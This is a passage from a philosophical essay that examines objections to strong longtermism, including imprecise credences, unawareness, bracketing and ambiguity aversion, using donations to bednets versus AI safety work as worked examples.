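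His essay won first prize in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, objects in Aldred and Tremlett (2026), *Results*, that being best on a single function is weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. Thornley has also conceded that his practical test for finding the actions to discard does not work.

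Splitting the money works in the example only because the gains are larger than the losses. If one project speeds AI up and the other slows it down by the same amount, each might gain 100 lives on one function and lose 100 on the other. An even split then has an expected value of zero on both functions, so bednets are better. If the representor also contains a function midway between p and q, both projects have an expected value of zero on it, and bednets are best. Strong longtermism then fails on that function unless some other far-future project does well on it. Greaves and MacAskill can reasonably hope for such a project, but they would need to show that one exists for every function of this kind.

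### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The discussion so far assumes that the donor has thought of the relevant effects. In section 7.2, Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons why being unaware of some of them should not change the method. First, a model that omits details is like one that omits facts. Learning more might change the decision, but that possibility does not make the present decision irrational. Second, the agent can cover omitted possibilities with a catch-all, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Third, if the best options have not occurred to anyone, the far-future benefits available are even larger than the paper estimates.

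The catch-all needs a value as well as a probability. Suppose a donor gives a credence of one half to the effects she has imagined, which save 100 lives per $100, and one half to the catch-all. If the value of her donation under the catch-all could be anything from −300 to +300 lives, the donation's expected value ranges from −100 to +200 lives. Greaves and MacAskill say that their own estimates are reasonable after allowing for unawareness, but they do not explain how to narrow that range. Their third reason concerns options that nobody has thought of, so it does not help with the unknown consequences of a known option.

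DiGiovanni builds a much broader argument on this difficulty. In his 2026 summary, he argues that we understand the consequences of any two actions too coarsely to compare their expected values. We therefore have no justification, based on impartial concern for everyone, for preferring any action to any other. He denies that unknown effects simply cancel, because discovering one new consequence should change our expectations about those still undiscovered, which upsets any perfect balance between good and bad. A commenter on the summary replied that we can then correct our estimates in the direction of the discoveries. This works if most discoveries point the same way. If they have repeatedly reversed the verdict, we have evidence that our estimates are unreliable but not of which way to adjust them.

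Other entries to the competition defended acting on current estimates. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West argues that a person who meets a new argument often already had the relevant facts but had not worked out what they implied. On this view, an estimate is the latest result of an unfinished calculation. This develops Greaves and MacAskill's first reason and explains how people can revise their views without having been irrational, but it does not show that the latest estimate has the right sign.

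Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) argues more pragmatically that if DiGiovanni is right, no action is better supported than another, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. He thinks they should act on those reasons when impartial calculation doesn't favor any action, and that someone who ignores the problem may act against them.

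Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) suggests a better approach. Buhler starts with a case where pressing a button is certain to cause a catastrophe, so a preference for not pressing it is clearly justified. He then adds the complications of real decisions one at a time, looking for the point where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. He does not claim to have found a real choice that falls before that point, but he questions DiGiovanni's assumption that there are none. This approach suits Greaves and MacAskill, who need only one far-future project with a clear enough advantage.

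Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition drew 76 essays and did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who had all helped develop the arguments under discussion.

### Research and saving

In section 4.4, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure how to help the far future could fund research into the question or save its money until an opportunity appears. They argue that these options set a high bar for critics, who must hold that every present option has a negligible effect on the far future's expected value and that nobody will ever find a better one.

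This is a good answer to someone who thinks that the far future is beyond our influence, but the imprecision objection is that our effects may be large and their direction unclear, and research may not settle the direction. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If its signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000, that is slightly more evidence in favour of a pause, but someone who had no idea whether a pause would help should still have no idea. In the same way, research may answer some parts of a question while the verdict still depends on parts it cannot answer. Publishing the findings could also do harm, for example by inspiring a badly designed pause. However, a critic who lets a single function on which research does net harm block the case for research is relying on the veto that Lewis objects to.

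Saving has a similar weakness. Greaves and MacAskill cite a historical return of about 7 per cent a year on risky investments, at which $1 becomes about $870 in a century. They expect lower returns in future, but argue that growth would outweigh even a 90 per cent chance that some later government misuses the fund. At 7 per cent, the remaining 10 per cent chance is worth $87. At 3 per cent it is worth about $1.90, still more than the original dollar. These figures are right only if misused money is wasted and does no harm. If it did as much harm per dollar as well-spent money does good, a 90 per cent chance of misuse would make the fund harmful in expectation.

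### Setting aside unclear effects

None of these problems is a reason to prefer bednets, whose own long-run effects are also unclear. A critic who prefers bednets needs a principle for ignoring the unclear effects and acting on the rest. In 2019 MacAskill suggested choosing one action over another if it does more expected good on every credence function during some period, and the reverse is not true during any period. Bednets clearly do more good in the next few years, so the principle recommends them if no later period clearly favours AI safety.

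Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop the idea in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). They propose two ways to set aside, or "bracket", the consequences about which an agent is clueless. Suppose that action A would affect three people as follows, compared with action B:

| Person | Function p | Function q |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | −1 | −1 |
| Yusuf | +5 | −2 |
| Zoe | −2 | +5 |
| Total | +2 | +2 |

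In bottom-up bracketing, the agent considers each person separately. It is unclear whether A or B is better for Yusuf, and likewise for Zoe, so the agent sets both people aside and chooses B because it is better for Xavier. In top-down bracketing, the agent considers the largest group for which one option is clearly better. That group is all three people, and A is better for them overall, so the agent chooses A.

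The difference matters for longtermism because safety work might clearly improve the future as a whole while leaving it unclear whether any particular future person would benefit. Bottom-up bracketing could then favour bednets even if Greaves and MacAskill were right about the total, while top-down bracketing would favour safety work.

An essay by a pseudonymous author, which shared second prize in the competition, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that altruism is ultimately concern for particular people. In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen replies that the result may depend on how one identifies the same person across outcomes. DiGiovanni found the essay persuasive but doubts that bracketing will provide much practical guidance. Donating bednets seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and if we cannot weigh these effects against each other, bracketing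 does not clearly favour the donation either.

DiGiovanni also applies the idea to moral theories in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). An agent would set aside any theory that gives no verdict and follow the others she finds plausible. If impartial calculation about the far future gives no verdict, she might act on a duty to oppose present wrongs such as factory farming.

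## Does ambiguity aversion count against trying to improve the far future?

Under the maximality rule, a donor who cannot rank bednets against AI safety may choose either, whereas ambiguity aversion would give her a reason to choose bednets. Trials put limits on how many deaths a batch of nets prevents, but nobody can run a trial on preventing extinction. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024), Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Teruji Thomas write that the effectiveness of work to prevent extinction is often a matter of guesswork. They make an exception for asteroid detection, where the evidence constrains the estimates fairly well.

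The paper uses a standard formula for ambiguity aversion, the alpha-maxmin model. It gives each option *a* the value

V(*a*) = (1 − α) × (highest expected value of *a*) + α × (lowest expected value of *a*),

where the highest and lowest values are those found anywhere in the agent's representor. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. Values above one half count as ambiguity averse, and α = 1 gives the worst-case rule.

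The formula shows how averse a donor must be for the objection to work. Suppose she cares about the lives that her own $100 saves, and bednets save 0.025 lives on every probability function. If AI safety saves between 0.001 and 100 lives, depending on the function, she prefers bednets only if α is above about 0.9998, which is close to the worst-case rule. If the spending might backfire, so that the range is −20 to 100, she prefers bednets once α passes 0.83. If the range is −100 to 100, any ambiguity aversion is enough. Uncertainty about the size of the benefit therefore gives her little reason to prefer bednets unless she is extremely ambiguity averse. The objection depends mostly on the possibility of doing harm, which was also the problem for the reply to the imprecision objection.

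### Bednets are ambiguous too

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill dropped their 2019 reply about the long-run effects of bednets from the section on ambiguity. Greaves and colleagues mention the reply again in a footnote and add that near-term projects may be more ambiguous than efforts to prevent extinction.

In the earlier illustration of Mogensen's argument, a $4,500 gift to bednets was worth between −9,999 and +10,001 lives, compared with a gift to Make-A-Wish. If the same range applies when the gift is compared with doing nothing, the gift is worth 10,001 − 20,000α lives under the formula, which is negative for any α above 0.50005. At α = 0.6 it is worth about −2,000 lives, so a donor who follows the formula keeps her money.

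This is a good answer to anyone who recommends bednets because of ambiguity aversion. But it does not strengthen the case for funding AI safety, since a donor put off by the ambiguity of both projects will fund neither. A critic could still favour bednets by applying ambiguity aversion only to the effects we have evidence about, but would then need a reason to ignore the other effects, as defenders of bracketing do.

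### Ambiguity in the world or in one's own contribution

In the reply that appears in both versions, Greaves and MacAskill distinguish between a donor's aversion to ambiguity about how good the world will be and her aversion to ambiguity about how much she improves it. They think the objection needs the second attitude, and that the first suits an altruist better.

A footnote in the 2021 paper shows how the two come apart, using Ellsberg's urns. Suppose you already stand to receive $100 if a ball drawn from the ambiguous urn is red. You may now add a $100 bet on black, either on that same draw or on a draw from the urn with 50 balls of each colour. The expected winnings, over every possible mix of balls in the ambiguous urn, are these:

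| Added bet | From the new bet | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Black from the 50–50 urn | $50 | $50 to $150 |
| Black from the ambiguous urn | $0 to $100 | $100 |

Someone who dislikes ambiguity in her total winnings should choose the ambiguous urn, because the two bets on it cancel out and guarantee her $100. Someone who looks only at the new bet would choose the 50–50 urn.

The world resembles the existing gamble. Greaves and MacAskill cite a literature review and a survey of conference participants in which estimates of extinction risk range from about 1 to 50 per cent. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would add to this ambiguity.

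To illustrate with an invented effect, suppose a donation is certain to cut the risk by one hundredth of its value, whatever that is. The range of 1 to 50 per cent becomes 0.99 to 49.5 per cent, which is slightly narrower, and the worst case improves by half a percentage point. A donor who is averse to ambiguity about the state of the world therefore has good reason to give.

Now suppose that the project could do anything from cutting the risk by 1 per cent to raising it by 0.1 per cent, again in proportion to the risk, and that any of these effects could occur at any level of risk. The project then raises the worst-case risk from 50 to 50.05 per cent. A donor who follows the worst-case rule does nothing, or gives to bednets if she thinks they have no long-run effects. The reply therefore requires some confidence that the project will not backfire, which is open to doubt because AI safety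 work might backfire in various ways.

This reply requires less confidence that the project won't backfire than the reply to the imprecision objection did. If the project could backfire only on functions that put the risk near 1 per cent, the worst case would still improve from 50 to 49.5 per cent. Someone who chooses by the worst case needs assurance about the functions that put the risk highest. Under the maximality rule, a single function on which the project does harm can leave the project unranked, even if that function puts the risk very low.

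The alpha-maxmin formula is also a crude guide here. When the effects range from a cut in the risk to an increase, the formula favours the donation only if α is below one sixth, so even a donor with α = 0.5, who is neutral in the model, would refuse. This is because the formula uses only the best and worst functions. It gives no weight to the function on which the risk is 50 per cent and the donation cuts it by half a point, which is ten times the possible increase.

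Greaves and MacAskill refer readers to a manuscript with Mogensen, "Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and longtermism", for a fuller treatment. The 2022 paper lists it as unpublished, and no published version seems to have appeared since. Without it, very little published argument supports their claim that work on extinction risk adds no ambiguity to the state of the world.

### The case against caring about one's own difference

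Greaves and colleagues give a much fuller defence of the claim that altruists should care about the world. They define pure benevolence as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. Someone with difference-making preferences instead prefers the option with which she herself does more good, compared with doing nothing. The two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice, but they differ in the case of Jon, who can help after a landslide. In a severe landslide he would save six people while 14 died, and in a mild one he would save two while one died. If Jon wants to make the biggest difference he can, he will hope for the severe landslide, even though more people would die in it.

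Jon's wish does no harm, since he cannot choose the landslide. Under ambiguity, though, such preferences can affect what people do. In the paper's main example, Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of Ellsberg's urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the 50–50 urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the ambiguous urn does as much good as saving 10 + *x* lives.

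Let *x* be 0.5, and let both women's credences that the ambiguous urn yields black range from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on the 50–50 urn saves 5 lives in expectation. A bet on the ambiguous urn is worth between 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2 and 0.6 × 10.5 = 6.3, so its value under the formula is 6.3 − 2.1α, which is less than 5 when α is above 0.62. Two women who are this averse to ambiguity in their own contributions will both bet on the 50–50 urn. Exactly one of them will win, saving 10 lives. If both had bet on the ambiguous urn, exactly one would also have won, but the result would have been worth 10.5 lives, so the outcome they jointly chose is certain to be worse.

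Greaves and colleagues argue that truly benevolent preferences could not have this result when people share the same credences. They prove that it cannot happen to people who maximise the expected value of the same good. But people who are averse to ambiguity in the total can still end up with 10 lives. With α at 0.7, for example, a woman who expects the other to bet on the 50–50 urn will do the same, because switching would make the total ambiguous. If they talk first, though, they can agree on the ambiguous urn, and neither will then want to switch. Talking does not help the women who care about their own contributions, because each prefers the 50–50 urn whatever the other does.

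Greaves and colleagues conclude only that the preferences conflict with benevolence. They do not claim that the preferences are irrational, or even always morally inappropriate. They also admit that the argument is not conclusive, since someone could insist that benevolent people may sometimes defeat their own cause in this way.

Ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes does not violate stochastic dominance, although risk aversion about it does. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. If it dominates on every probability function in the representor, it also has a higher expected value on each of them. This remains true after subtracting the value of doing nothing, so the option's highest and lowest expected values are both higher, and the alpha-maxmin formula ranks it above the other.

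### Can a donor defend the preference?

Greaves and colleagues themselves consider one defence, which is that a person who wants a meaningful life might reasonably care about having made a difference. Someone who pays for bednets can hope to look back on children who grew up because of her, while someone who funds work against extinction will almost certainly have changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues reply that many such people want their lives to be meaningful because they are benevolent, and that it is incoherent to seek that meaning through preferences that work against benevolence.

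This reply doesn't apply to a donor who openly wants an achievement of her own. But her wish doesn't affect which option is better, so it doesn't count against the axiological thesis. At most, it affects what she ought to do, and only if morality lets her favour a personal project when the stakes for others are this high.

Another defence appeals to the difference people make as a group. If Bussaba and Rochana are averse to ambiguity in what they achieve together, they can agree on the ambiguous urn. The paper makes the same point about risk, but raises the question of why the group should include only these two people. If it includes everyone, little remains of the special concern with the difference one makes oneself.

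The forum post *Better difference-making views* is sympathetic to difference-making but criticizes the usual version, which compares every option with doing nothing. This comparison gives inaction a special status, which is hard to justify if only consequences matter. It may also lead to general inaction, since almost any project might backfire. And it can discourage people from persuading others to adopt safer plans, because the possible benefits of the abandoned plans then count as possible losses. The post mainly addresses risk aversion, but some of its objections also apply to ambiguity aversion.

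One of its repairs is to measure the difference in both directions, treating first inaction and then the action as the default, and to subtract the second result from the first. In the alpha-maxmin formula, this removes the ambiguity aversion. If an action's advantage over inaction ranges from *l* to *h*, the first measurement gives (1 − α)*h* + α*l* and the second gives −(1 − α)*l* − α*h*. Subtracting leaves *h* + *l*, whatever α is. AI safety, with a range of −20 to 100 lives, scores 80, and bednets, where both ends of the range are 0.025, score 0.05. The repair makes the view treat action and inaction more evenly, but it also removes the view's reason for preferring bednets.

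### Risk and ambiguity pull in different directions

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) gives the most sympathetic treatment of ambiguity aversion in this debate. Buchak compares a steady programme, which does a small amount of good for certain, with "existential insurance", which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In her example, the catastrophe has a value of −100 and ordinary life a value of 0. The steady programme adds 1 unit and the insurance lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, so the two have the same expected value.

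If the reduction might be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the insurance is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units. An ambiguity-averse donor who puts three quarters of the weight on the lowest value and the rest on the highest counts it as 0.75 and prefers the steady programme. A risk-averse donor, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, prefers the insurance. A donor with both attitudes may prefer either option, depending on which attitude is stronger. Buchak points out that risk aversion is therefore no reason to choose the programme that is sure to make a difference. A donor who likes risk would prefer the steady programme to the insurance, but would prefer an "existential lottery", which raises the chance of something extremely good, to both. If the expected values are equal, only an ambiguity-averse donor can rank the steady programme above both the insurance and the lottery.

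The example assumes equal expected values, no chance that the insurance backfires, and a known risk of catastrophe before anyone gives. If that risk is not known, the result can reverse. Suppose it is somewhere between 1 and 50 per cent, and the insurance is sure to cut it by 4 per cent of its size. The insurance then adds between 0.04 and 2 units, so a donor who looks at the worst case for her own contribution still chooses the steady programme. But a donor who looks at the worst case for the world chooses the insurance, which raises the value from −50 to −48, while the steady programme raises it only to −49. When Buchak discusses splitting donations, she allows for this kind of exception, noting that a gift may hedge against existing ambiguity.

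Buchak also gives an example against Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 claim that maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome, supports strong longtermism because the worst outcomes are long-term catastrophes. Lowering the chance of a nuclear war does not make the war any less bad if it happens. A health programme that helps people in every outcome, including nuclear war, makes the worst outcome slightly better, so maximin ranks the programme higher. Greaves and MacAskill's claim holds only for projects that rule out the worst outcome or make it less bad.

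Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes toward ambiguity, adopt those of the people they are trying to help, or follow some objective standard. Since many people dislike ambiguity, either of the first two options could justify an ambiguity-averse choice. Buchak also asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. If it is collective, the relevant ambiguity is in what all donors achieve together, and the ambiguity of any one gift matters much less.

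### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill added a broader reply, that ambiguity aversion is natural and common but irrational. They say they follow a fairly widespread consensus and have nothing to add to the debate. For the arguments, they cite *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, a 2009 survey by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein.

An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008), sets out the case with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Every winning bet pays $10. A person who follows the worst-case rule values a bet on "red or yellow" at $6.67, since its chance of winning is exactly two thirds. She values a bet on "black or yellow" at only $3.33, because there may be no yellow balls.

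Now suppose that she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between red and black. She plans to choose red, which amounts to betting on "red or yellow". But if she learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds. The worst case for black is now better, so she switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow", the bet she valued less.

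Al-Najjar and Weinstein derive three embarrassments from cases like this:

- If she does not foresee the switch, she will pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "red or yellow", and end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee. She could have had "black or yellow" for free.
- If she does foresee it, she will pay up to $3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.
- If she makes herself stick to her plan, money she has already spent can affect her choice. Suppose that yellow pays $10 only if she pays a fee in advance. At a fee of $3 she pays and later bets on red. At $4 she does not pay and later bets on black, although the choice between red and black is otherwise the same.

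Some theorists avoid the switch by having her discard the probability functions that would cause it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs would then depend on her earlier plans as well as the evidence. They suspect that people dislike ambiguous bets because in ordinary life an opponent may have rigged the odds, and that they carry this sensible habit over to experiments where nobody can rig them.

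This is a strong case against treating ambiguity aversion as a requirement of rationality. It is less clear that it shows the attitude is never permissible, and the consensus is weaker than Greaves and MacAskill suggest. Al-Najjar and Weinstein were criticising a large literature that treats Ellsberg's choices as rational. Bonanno et al. explain in *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion* that the journal published their article to start a debate. One contributor, Nehring (2009), agrees in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that existing models fail to justify the choices, but argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust options and may break the usual rules of consistency in doing so.

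Greaves and MacAskill cite two defences of ambiguity aversion. One is *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (2018), in which Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve hold that there are good reasons to think people may give something up to avoid severe uncertainty, and base a theory of fair distribution on this. They open with the British government's decision in 2009 whether to spend £1.2 billion on preparing for swine flu. This example fits the state-of-the-world reading, since what matters is how the population will fare, regardless of who deserves the credit. In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), Jabarian challenges their theory with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment, in which the theory seems to recommend a choice that is wrong both morally and rationally.

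H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley offer the other defence. As Buchak describes their view, risk and ambiguity are part of the consequences themselves, and people can care about them for their own sake. A known one-half chance of a prize is then a different consequence from an unknown chance, so preferring it need not be a miscalculation. This is easier to accept for someone's own gambles than for charity. A donor who applied it to bednets would have to think that a precisely known chance of saving children is better for its own sake, even if it saves fewer of them in expectation.

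Proving ambiguity aversion irrational would also fail to answer the imprecision objection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly set aside Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, which Greaves and MacAskill cite as a foundation for the imprecise approach. A donor could therefore accept all of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments and still be unable to rank AI safety against bednets.
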